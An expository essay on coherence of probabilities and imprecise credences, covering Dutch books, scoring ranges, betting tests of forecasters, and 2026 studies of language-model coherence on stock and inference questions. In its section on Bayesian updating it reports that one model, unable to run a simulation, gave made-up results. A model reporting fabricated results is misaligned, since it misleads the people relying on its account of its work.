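| | H true | H false | Expected gain if H has probability 10% | Expected gain if H has probability 80% |
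|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5.00 |
| Bet on H | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10.00 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |

A reasoner with a single credence takes the bet against H if that credence is below 60% and the bet on H if it is above 40%, so it always takes at least one. If the reasoner has the range instead, many rules for choosing with ranges, including Walley's, permit it to refuse both. A reasoner that refuses both ends up $5 worse off than if it had accepted both, whether or not H is true.

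Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The reasoner could bet as if its credence were the midpoint, 45%, but then it would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, and evidence too vague to support an exact credence should not support an exact price either. It could narrow its range to 60–80% after refusing the bet against H, but refusing a bet is no more evidence for H than putting on a poncho is evidence of rain. Or it could plan to accept the second bet if it refuses the first. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. The bet on H has the same consequences for her whether or not she has just refused the bet against H, so Elga concludes that rationality cannot require her to take it in one case and not in the other. He rejects a rule against irrational sequences of choices for the same reason.

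Chandler replies that Elga has not shown that only single credences satisfy his principle. A slightly weaker principle is compatible with at least one theory of ranges, though not all, and Chandler finds no good argument in Elga's paper for the stronger version.

These numbers also seem to allow a direct reply. Suppose a reasoner ranks its options by their worst expected gain across the range, looks ahead, and counts the bets it already holds. If it holds the bet against H, adding the bet on H raises its worst expected gain from −$5 to +$5, so it would add it. If it has refused the bet against H, it would also refuse the bet on H and end with nothing. Because it foresees this, it accepts both bets and collects $5, without having to change its opinion or keep to a plan. Elga could still object that the rule sets exact buying and selling prices, 0.10 and 0.80 here, when the evidence seems too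 vague to determine them.

His conclusion is about perfect rationality. He sets aside ranges that arise because a reasoner's computer is too slow, and he grants that some of the rules he criticises may suit agents who fall short of the ideal. So his argument does not show that an AI system with an unfinished calculation should report a single number.

### Incomplete preferences

Economists call an agent's preferences complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A reasoner with a range of 10% to 80% for H fails this condition. It has no preference between Elga's bet on H and doing nothing, and it would still have none if the prize were a dollar larger. An indifferent agent would take the bet for the extra dollar, so the reasoner is not indifferent.

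Contrary to a frequent claim in writing on AI safety, the "coherence theorems" usually cited do not establish that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility or else risk choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. If they did, a capable AI system would have no gaps in its preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem takes this completeness as an axiom and does not involve exploitation, and de Finetti's theorem restricts only an agent's credences.

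Ruth Chang suggested a separate argument for completeness in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson developed it in a 2022 book. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A-minus, but has no preference between B and either of them. It may trade A for B and then B for A-minus, although it could have kept A. The agent can avoid this by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has turned down, so after trading away A, it keeps B. If its preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, this policy never forces it to act against a preference.

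With Elga's bets, this policy works the same way as the plan he rejected. An agent that refuses the bet against H has turned down a sure gain of $5, so the policy forbids it to refuse the bet on H as well. Elga's objection about Sally applies here too, because the policy makes an agent's choice depend on options that are no longer available. Defenders can answer that the policy doesn't violate any of the agent's preferences, so the agent loses nothing by following it.

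The policy requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, a practical limitation that seems more serious for AI systems. A language model offered the two bets in separate conversations, with no shared memory, may refuse both. A model with a stable single credence would accept at least one without remembering anything.

### Guarantees for the worst case

Ranges can also support a standard that guarantees a level of reward instead of ruling out certain losses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of this kind, for reasoners whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe in full. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions that specifies some features of the environment and leaves the rest open. The reasoner judges each policy by its worst expected reward across the set.

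Suppose that in each round a reasoner can either take a reward of 0.60 or guess a binary digit and receive 1 if it is right. In even rounds the digit is always 1, and in odd rounds it comes from a calculation too long for the reasoner to finish. The hypothesis "even digits are 1" leaves the probabilities of the odd digits unspecified, but a reasoner that accepts it can guess 1 in even rounds and take 0.60 in odd ones, which guarantees an average of 0.80. A hypothesis that left every digit open would guarantee only 0.60, so the reasoner gains by ruling possibilities out.

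Kosoy and Appel's learning results concern a reasoner that does not initially know which of its hypotheses is correct. For suitable classes of hypotheses, the reasoner's average reward in the limit is at least what a correct hypothesis guarantees. This result does not apply if none of the hypotheses is correct.

### Language models that give ranges

The simplest way to get ranges from a language model is to ask it for lower and upper probabilities. Yang and colleagues tried this in a 2026 study that *XU-RS* (2026) describes. *XU-RS* itself examines which words in a question widen a model's range.

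Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, build the range from several versions of one model. They keep the model fixed and train five adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, on the same data with different settings. Each adapter gives every answer a probability, and the lowest and highest of the five are that answer's lower and upper probabilities. The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every rival. Otherwise it returns all the answers that no rival beats in this way. For example, the system commits if the adapters give one answer between 0.55 and 0.80 and no other answer more than 0.35. If one adapter instead gave the favourite 0.40 and a rival 0.50, the system would return both.

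Manchingal and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. They committed less often when the evidence was bad. On open-ended questions about a passage, they committed to an answer 31–48% of the time, but only 4–8% of the time when the researchers substituted the wrong passage.

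Part of the benefit comes from having five adapters. With the Gemma model, the researchers ranked the passage questions by confidence and kept the top 80%. The credal system answered 85.0% of these correctly, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary average of the same five adapters. On another set of questions with passages, the average did slightly better, at 92.0% against 91.5%. The range helped more in detecting wrong passages. On that second set, the score based on the range ranked a question with a wrong passage as more doubtful than one with the right passage 88% of the time, compared with 72% for the better of two scores based on the average.

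These ranges meet Walley's criteria almost automatically, because each adapter's probabilities for the possible first words of an answer add up to 1, and the lowest values across a set of distributions are always fully coherent. Their coherence is therefore no evidence that the ranges are any good. Nor does it extend to related questions that the system answers separately. The width of the ranges also depends on the choice of adapters, since adding one can widen a range but never narrow it. Five adapters may agree because they share a mistake. The Gemma system committed to a refusal on 97% of the harmful requests it was given, which shows only that safety training had made the adapters agree.

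### Scoring a range

If an evaluator counts only how often an answer includes the truth, a system can get a perfect score by always giving the range "0 to 1", or by returning all four options on a four-option question. Manchingal and colleagues avoid this by comparing systems that answer the same share of questions, or that return sets of the same size.

Bets at random prices offer another solution. The evaluator draws a price between 0 and 1, with every price equally likely, and the system buys if the price is below its range, sells if it is above, and otherwise does nothing. Its average gain works out at ½ minus the mean of the squared errors of the two ends of its range. A single credence is a range with no width, so it receives ½ minus its Brier score. The result is very different if an opponent who knows the answer chooses whether to buy or sell at the system's own prices:

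| Report | Random price, statement true | Random price, statement false | Informed opponent, statement true | Informed opponent, statement false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | +0.24 | +0.24 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.49 | −0.31 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| 0.8 to 1 | +0.48 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.80 |

When prices are random, the range from 0 to 1 earns nothing, and every range scores worse than its midpoint by the square of half the range's width. A system maximizing its score would therefore always report a single number. Against the informed opponent, the range from 0 to 1 is the only report in the table that never loses. Whether to report a range thus depends on how the prices are set, and neither test alone gives a system a reason to choose a moderate width.

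An evaluator who wants to reward useful caution can state the penalty for a wrong answer. Manchingal and colleagues describe a rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts κ points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining. If the lower probability of an answer is p, the worst expected score for giving it is p − κ(1 − p), so the system should answer only if p is at least κ/(1 + κ). That threshold is 0.5 when κ is 1 and 0.9 when κ is 9. A system that always declines scores 0, and it can improve its expected score by answering when p is above the threshold.

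The ranking can depend on κ. Suppose one system answers 80% of the questions and is right on 95% of those, while another answers them all and is right on 88%. If κ is 1, the cautious system averages 0.72 points per question and the other averages 0.76. If κ is 9, the cautious system averages 0.40 and the other averages −0.20. The evaluator should choose κ based on how much harm a wrong answer would do in actual use, and announce it before the test.

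## Judging by losses that actually occur

The standards of coherence depend on losses that would occur in some set of possible worlds. An evaluator could instead wait and count the losses that actually occur. Milne was right that a single lost bet is not a Dutch book, but a long record of results can still count against a forecaster. An evaluator can keep such a record without listing possible worlds or proving that any bets must lose, and the record can include forecasts about theorems as well as the weather.

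### Coherent beliefs with terrible consequences

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, use an example about HIV to argue for judging beliefs by their results. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and 1% sure that it does, is coherent. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief and failed to provide timely treatment, which led to an estimated 330,000 deaths. Someone who gives 99.9% to "HIV causes AIDS" and 1% to its negation is incoherent, but far closer to the truth.

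A defender of coherence can accept this, since coherence was never supposed to be enough for accuracy. The claim that incoherence seldom causes losses is more damaging. Arkes and colleagues searched for cases of a "money pump", in which someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A keeps paying to swap one for another. They found 107 articles, none of which showed this happening to anyone. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Only four tested whether the reversals cost people money, and in all four the losses or the reversals shrank once people were exploited. In one experiment the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

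As Arkes and colleagues acknowledge, a lack of evidence that incoherence is harmful doesn't show that it is harmless. Their literature search paired "money pump" and "Dutch book" with words for transitivity, a property of preferences, so it probably missed studies of incoherent credences. The people who learned so quickly did so while an opponent was taking their money, which suggests that incoherence does little harm mainly when there is no such opponent.

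More direct support comes from a study of beliefs by Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who asked 125 academics, nearly all economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. The researchers checked each person's probabilities against Bayes' rule and against the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The study covered only one group and one subject, and language models may differ.

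Checking for coherence also takes time. Arkes and colleagues imagine a person with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances. Those 3,000 beliefs form 4,498,500 pairs, and comparing one pair a second would take 156 eight-hour days (they say over six years, apparently by mistake). A computer could compare that many pairs quickly, but full coherence requires much more than agreement between pairs.

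Arkes and colleagues do value consistency where it serves a further goal, such as equal treatment in court. In an experiment they describe, legal professionals read files on rape cases that depended on DNA evidence. 45% found the defendant guilty when the files gave the evidence as conditional probabilities, compared with 32% when the files gave the same evidence as numbers of people. If a language model's advice changes with the wording of a question, its users get unequal treatment in the same way, even if nobody ever bets against it.

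### When losses push a system towards coherence

The mere possibility of loss does not change a system. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, lists roughly what has to be true before it would:

- The system can detect its own incoherence.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the system to give the problem priority.
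- The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
- It is able to change its own preferences.

The list is about preferences, but similar conditions apply to credences. A language model with fixed weights cannot permanently change its credences, and it cannot detect a conflict between answers in separate conversations if it has no record of them. Its developer can do both. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three routes to greater coherence: a system may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may reform it, or more coherent systems may outcompete it. Nobody knows how strong these pressures are, though Grace points out that they have not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

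The pressure to be coherent therefore depends on where a system is used. No one is trying to exploit a model that tells hikers the chance of rain. A model that quotes insurance prices may face thousands of customers looking for two quotes that conflict, and its owner will see the losses in the accounts.

### Calibration and the prequential principle

If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Evaluators need many forecasts to judge a forecaster, and the simplest check is calibration. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, explains that a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, events given a 30% chance occur 30% of the time, for example. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) cites a forecaster in Chicago who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976 and was very well calibrated.

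Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose it rains on half the days when the barometer is falling and on a tenth of the other days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. One who says 50% when the barometer is falling and 10% otherwise is also perfectly calibrated, but much more useful. A proper score such as average squared error distinguishes the two, giving 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.17 for the second, where lower is better.

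Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster must be certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run, if it learns the outcomes as it goes along. Dawid saw "destructive implications" in this result. Many coherent forecasters are in fact miscalibrated, but they cannot take seriously the possibility that they are, so only the outcomes can show it.

Dawid's broader proposal was the prequential principle, whose name blends "predictive" and "sequential". Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* (1999) defines the weak form as requiring that a criterion for judging a forecaster depend on the forecaster's strategy only through the forecasts actually issued. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) adds that the principle excludes outcomes that nobody observed. De Finetti's criterion, by contrast, depends on what would happen in every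 possible world.

The principle suits language models because an evaluator can apply it without access to a model's weights or reasoning. It also sensibly favors Yuan's ten equal credences about a remote digit of pi over certainty about one digit chosen at random. The equal credences have a squared error of 0.90 whatever the digit is, while the certainty has an average squared error of 1.80. But an evaluator can mistake luck for skill when the record is short. Dawid still has doubts about the formulation, and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) he calls it "a rather vague principle" and more of a "meta-principle".

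### A sceptic's capital

In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), the statistician Glenn Shafer proposed a measure of how strongly a record counts against the forecaster. A sceptic starts with $1 and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own prices, never risking more money than the sceptic has at the time. The factor by which the sceptic multiplies the original $1 measures the evidence against the forecasts.

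Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance every day, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 50%. Each day the sceptic puts all their capital into a ticket that multiplies it by 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 if it rains and by 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 if it doesn't. By the forecaster's probabilities, the ticket is worth what it costs, since 0.7 × (0.5/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.5/0.3) = 1. One rainy day and one dry day together multiply the capital by about 1.19.

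| Record | Sceptic's capital |
|---|---|
| 20 days, 14 with rain | $0.19 |
| 20 days, 10 with rain | $5.72 |
| 40 days, 20 with rain | $32.69 |
| 60 days, 30 with rain | $186.91 |

Shafer suggests that multiplying the money by 5 might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. A theorem supports this reading. If the forecaster's probabilities are correct, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains, however long the betting continues. The chance of ever reaching $100 is thus at most 1%, and the sceptic can stop at any time without weakening the result. For comparison with ordinary statistical tests, Vovk (2020), in *Comment on Glenn Shafer's "Testing by betting"*, equates a p-value of 5% with a factor of about 3.2 and one of 1% with a factor of 10. (A p-value is the probability of a result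 at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true.)

Coherence does not protect a forecaster from such losses. The same sceptic, betting against the forecaster who gives rain a 99% chance during a drought, multiplies the capital by 50 on the first dry day and has $2,500 after the second.

A sceptic can also use information that a calibration check ignores. *Bet on Features* (2026), which tests forecasters in this way, describes calibration on average as the weakest requirement and calibration with respect to a full list of features as the strongest. Against the forecaster who says 30% every day, a sceptic who bets using a probability of 50% or 10%, depending on the barometer reading, would have $7.65 after 20 typical days, 10 with each reading. This gain shows that the forecaster failed to use the barometer if the forecaster had one too, and otherwise shows only that the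 sceptic knew more.

The sceptic resembles the traders in logical induction, except that the sceptic's capital can be interpreted after any number of rounds. The sceptic must choose each bet before learning its outcome. When forecasts reach several periods ahead, the sceptic must also place new bets before the old ones have settled. According to *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026), simply multiplying the results is then no longer valid. The paper describes corrections.

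### Coherence over time

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after seeing new data, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to that data. Suppose a model gives rain on Saturday a 60% chance. It assigns equal probability to a low or high pressure reading tomorrow, and would raise its forecast to 80% after a low reading or lower it to 20% after a high one. Those forecasts average 50%, not 60%, so the model is incoherent.

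A bookmaker can exploit the gap with three trades, each at a price the model considers fair:

1. Today, the bookmaker sells the model a bet that pays 1 if it rains, for 0.60.
2. Also today, the bookmaker buys from the model a contract that pays whatever tomorrow's forecast is, for 0.50.
3. Tomorrow, the bookmaker buys a bet on rain from the model at the new price, 0.80 or 0.20.

The model receives the new price for the bet on rain and immediately pays out the same amount on the contract. On Saturday the two bets on rain cancel, so the model has lost 0.10 whatever the reading was and whether or not it rained.

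Reason and colleagues also calculated the most a bookmaker can be sure of taking if the model must always hold enough money to cover the most it could owe on the contracts it has sold. This is D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth, where D is the largest gap, over all events, between the current probability and the average future one. Here D is 0.10. If the model starts with wealth of 1, the bookmaker can make each trade at up to 1/1.1 of the size above, and the model loses 0.10/1.10, or about 9% of its money. We cannot tell from the gap whether today's forecast or tomorrow's is at fault.

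Reason and colleagues tested whether this kind of incoherence affects decisions that don't involve a bookmaker. Their models had to choose which data to collect next. One formula for rating the options takes the uncertainty in the model's current prediction and subtracts the expected uncertainty after the update. Another replaces the first term with the uncertainty in the average future prediction. The two first terms are equal for a coherent model, so the formulas always select the same data.

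For eight approximate models on 1,000 artificial classification problems, the formulas disagreed on 26–80% of decisions, but they never disagreed for a model that applied Bayes' rule exactly. The more incoherent models generally had more distorted ratings. However, the amount each disagreement added to the logarithmic penalty depended mainly on the model's accuracy and was unrelated to its degree of incoherence. For example, of two models that were about equally incoherent, one had disagreements on 80% of decisions, each adding 0.030 to the penalty, while the other had disagreements on 26%, each adding 0.0035.

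Incoherence did hurt performance in a simpler experiment. A model that ignored correlations between its own parameters started with 25 data points and chose 100 more. When it chose them with the formula based on its current prediction, it ended up with worse data than random selection would have given it. With the other formula, the same model came within 0.008 of exact Bayesian performance. Changing only the formula would therefore have avoided nearly all the loss.

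On real data, too, a more accurate model could be less coherent. One version or another of TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data, had the lowest logarithmic penalty on seven of eight datasets. On the five classification datasets, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a nearly coherent rival that was generally less accurate. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict" and recommend choosing between models by testing them on new data. They did not test language models, and the decisions they studied involved only one update at a time. They suggest the effects may compound in longer plans.

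### What a good record can miss

An evaluator can't score a forecast about 2100 before people have to rely on it, and some claims are never resolved. Asking about past events avoids the wait, but a model may have learned the answers in training. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that most claims of AI forecasters matching the best humans came from tests on questions already resolved, and that live tests had not reliably reproduced those results. On live questions, professional forecasters still outperformed individual AI systems in May 2026.

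Rare disasters are a worse problem. Suppose a system puts the chance of an accident at one in a million per day, when the true chance is one in 10,000. There is a 90% chance that no accident happens in 1,000 days. The system's record would then look nearly perfect, and a sceptic who had bet on the true probability would be down from $1 to about $0.91. A single accident would have raised the sceptic's capital to about $91, but only after the harm had occurred.

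A coherence check might have found the mistake in advance. If the same system puts the chance of at least one accident in the coming year at 1%, its answers conflict, because 365 daily chances of one in a million add up to less than 0.04%. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, but it gives the evaluator a reason to investigate.

Future opponents may also be stronger than past ones, so a record without losses is reassuring only about opponents like those the system has already met. In the experiments that Arkes and colleagues reviewed, experimenters exploited people over a few rounds, and those people soon learned to protect themselves. But a program can put one question to a language model in thousands of wordings and trade on every difference in the answers. A model with fixed weights will repeat its mistake until its developer intervenes.

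### Scoring credences in settled conjectures

Mathematicians can't avoid having credences in unproved statements. They have to judge which ones are likely to be true to use their time wisely (Gowers 2023). Until 2026, these credences were hard to score because famous conjectures were rarely settled.

A copy of the Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true* from about late 2024 shows that 63 forecasters together gave the hypothesis a 92% chance of being true if it was settled by 2100. That credence fails the classical standard, but if the hypothesis is proved, its squared-error penalty would be only 0.0064, compared with 0.25 for a credence of 50%. That one outcome wouldn't show whether 92% was well calibrated, and a credence of 99% would score even better.

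Forecasts of when a proof would come did much worse. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* described the hypothesis as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. The 2025 reasoner had a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis and 0.05 in a published proof by the end of 2026. Its squared errors are now 0.01 and 0.90, so an evaluator should score the two questions separately.

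The wording of a question can decide how a forecast is scored. In a small prediction market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, traders had put 86% on no proof, 8% on a collaboration between humans and AI, and 3% each on humans or AI alone. These prices look terrible after November 2026, but the market's rules require publication in a prestigious journal, so a computer-certified proof does not yet settle the market.

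By contrast, two standard hypotheses in computer science turned out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and an obvious method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and a standard method takes about n³ steps. The hypotheses were that no method could lower these exponents. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both by simplifying and strengthening a proof from an internal Anthropic model, which lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

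Researchers had seldom put numbers on their confidence. Abboud, Williams and Yu (2018), in *Matching Triangles and Basing Hardness on an Extremely Popular Conjecture*, noted that there was only circumstantial evidence for these hypotheses and a third one, about the difficulty of logical puzzles. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu called it "very believable" that at least one of the three was true. That claim now depends entirely on the third. No one can compute a squared error for "very believable". Exact wording also matters, since Grønlund and Pettie (2014), in *Threesomes, Degenerates, and Love Triangles*, had already refuted an earlier version of the 3SUM conjecture that ruled out even small savings on n² steps.

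Suppose a computer scientist had a credence of 0.9 in each of the two hypotheses and in the Riemann hypothesis. The squared errors are 0.81, 0.81 and 0.01. Their average is 0.54, more than twice the 0.25 for a credence of 0.5 in all three. Suppose also that a sceptic with a credence of 0.5 in each had bet against the computer scientist. The two refutations came in one paper, so the sceptic would have had to place both bets before either paid out. If the sceptic put half of the $1 on each, both bets would multiply their stakes by 0.5/0.1 = 5, for a total of $5. Betting the $5 on the Riemann hypothesis would then multiply it by 0.5/0.9, leaving $2.78. This is less than the factor of 5 that Shafer thought might merit attention, so these three results are weak evidence against the computer scientist's judgement.

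The computer scientist may not have lost anything else either. For a list of a million numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra overhead. Anyone who had relied on the 3SUM hypothesis to decide against looking for a faster program would have made much the same decision after its refutation.

Settled conjectures are also a biased sample. A single faster method refutes a hypothesis about running times, but nobody knows how to prove such hypotheses. Suppose a researcher has a credence of 0.9 in each of 100 such hypotheses, and 90 are true. If others refute the 10 false ones and the rest stay open, the researcher will have been wrong in every settled case despite being perfectly calibrated.

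Larger samples are now possible. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. If the problems were independent and the AI had not found some kinds of answer easier to reach, someone who had recorded an answer to each with a credence of 0.9 could expect about 650 to be right, with a standard deviation of about 8. For a fair test, an evaluator would have to collect the credences, with the exact statements they applied to, before the answers came out.

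## What coherence tests of language models have found

In the autumn of 2026, several research groups tested the coherence of language models on questions with simple logical relations, such as whether a share will rise and whether it won't. Because these relations are simple, an opponent could find the losing bets from the model's prices alone, and the difficulty of mathematics can't explain a failure.

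### How incoherent current models are

In September 2026 Andrews and Sarkar published a test of 15 models on stock returns. They drew 50 trading days from the second half of 2025 and two stocks for each day, for 100 stock-days in total. For each stock-day, a model saw the date and the previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the name of the stock. The next return on this scale could be below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These four ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model priced each event in a separate session, without seeing its other answers. About 95% of the study's 365,100 answers came from one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar used to try out different ways of asking.

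They used the linear program described earlier to compute the profit per unit staked that an opponent could guarantee. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average, 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 the highest, 0.199. This profit equals the largest correction that any single price needs, which averaged about 0.2 percentage points for the first model and about 20 for the second. The models reported four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Even against GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed profit was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days, though it was below 0.001 on 52.

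Incoherence grew when the questions had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the returns of two stocks and added joint questions, such as whether both would land in their lowest range. The guaranteed profit rose by 0.0024 on average. Since extra questions can never lower this measure, they also compared sets of eight questions. In some sets, four joint questions covered every way in which one stock could land in a given range, so their prices had to add up to the price of that range. In the other sets, the joint questions were spread over different ranges, so this constraint didn't apply. The guaranteed profit was higher in the sets with the constraint, by 0.001 for pairs of stocks and 0.002 for pairs of days.

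The same method works on forecasts that nobody can check yet. For questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years later, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008. The ten-year forecasts can't be scored against outcomes until 2035.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on probabilities that depend on something they have to infer. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful, with 85% of its reports correct, or careless, with 55% correct, and the item gives their track records. The correct probability of closure is 0.307. The chance that one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258. If it is careful, the probability of closure is 0.114, and if it is careless, 0.374. These numbers fit together by the law of total probability:

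0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each number in a separate call, then compared the model's direct answer with the result of combining its other answers, which Potash calls its decomposition. Suppose a model gets all the other numbers right but gives closure a probability of 0.40. An opponent could sell it a bet on closure for 0.40 and arrange to buy the same bet back for 0.114 if the Gazette turns out to be careful or 0.374 if it turns out to be careless. By adding a side bet on whether the Gazette is careful, the opponent could make the two profits equal and gain about 0.09 either way.

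Each model answered the same 1,590 prompts. Potash measured the gap between the two answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Probabilities of 0.40 and 0.307 differ by 0.41 in log-odds.

A gap can arise because a model's answers shift with the wording, or because its judgments conflict under any wording. To separate the two, Potash worded some questions three ways. Gaps of −0.3, 0 and +0.3 on the same question average to zero and are noise, while a gap of 0.3 in all three wordings is persistent.

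| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Wording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

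(The persistent part is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the average.)

The two best models were within 2 percentage points of their own decompositions on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but most of GLM's was noise that averaging several answers would reduce, while much of Gemini's would remain. The persistent gaps differed in direction from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove them. These estimates rest on only 83 comparisons and are very uncertain. For example, the persistent part of Opus's gap could be as high as 0.14.

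All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the artificial items that stated every number. The gaps grew when items described probabilities in words such as "usually", and grew most when a claim had several linked parts, where Haiku's average gap reached 0.80. DeepSeek also made a calculation error in an item about batteries. It gave every component correctly, and together these implied that slow charging would preserve the capacity of 60.5% of batteries, but its direct answer was 67.35%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly.

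Longer reasoning did not improve coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest tokens, and when rewording a question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a large effect of reasoning in a different comparison, which tested whether models revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein as one of eight types by choosing among six experiments. It received the starting probabilities and an exact description of how each experiment behaves. Without reasoning, five open models ended up giving the correct type a probability more than 30 percentage points below that given by a program that applied Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. With reasoning switched on, the three models that allowed it came close to the exact probabilities,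 and one, Gemma-4-31B, matched the program throughout.

A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and it reported made-up results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program. All of Potash's models reasoned before answering, so the two studies are compatible. Having some room to calculate, or a tool that calculates, seems to matter much more than reasoning at greater length.

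### Whether incoherence signals error

If incoherent answers are also inaccurate, an evaluator can use coherence tests to find errors before the outcomes are known. The strongest evidence for this link is a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both measures.

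The correlation between coherence and accuracy is impressive, but the models' accuracy scores hardly differed. Average squared errors ran from 0.197 to 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy, compared with 101 in coherence. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who knew their general spread but nothing about the particular stock would expect a squared error of about 0.205, so the models did about as well as that forecaster. In such a test, the main way to be less accurate is to stray from well-known frequencies, which easily makes answers incoherent too. The correlation could be much weaker on a subject where some models know more than others.

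Part of the correlation also follows from the mathematics. Predd and colleagues proved that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent ones lowers the squared error whatever the outcome. The largest such change for Mistral Small 3.2 was 0.199, so correcting its probabilities would lower its average squared error by at least 0.0028, about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models.

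Within each model, Potash found rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62 between the gap separating the direct answer from the decomposition and the error of the direct answer. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had two to five times the error of those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Potash points out that this relation is partly mechanical, because if the direct answer and the decomposition differ by 0.5, their errors must add up to at least 0.5. Even if the two errors were unrelated, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would be about 0.37. The observed correlations are higher, but not by enough to show that incoherence reveals much about error beyond what this arithmetic implies.

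A gap between a model's direct answer and its decomposition also does not show which one to trust. On items with large gaps, Gemini's decomposition was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, while Haiku's was closer only 28% of the time. Across all items, replacing direct answers with decompositions would have made most answers worse for every model.

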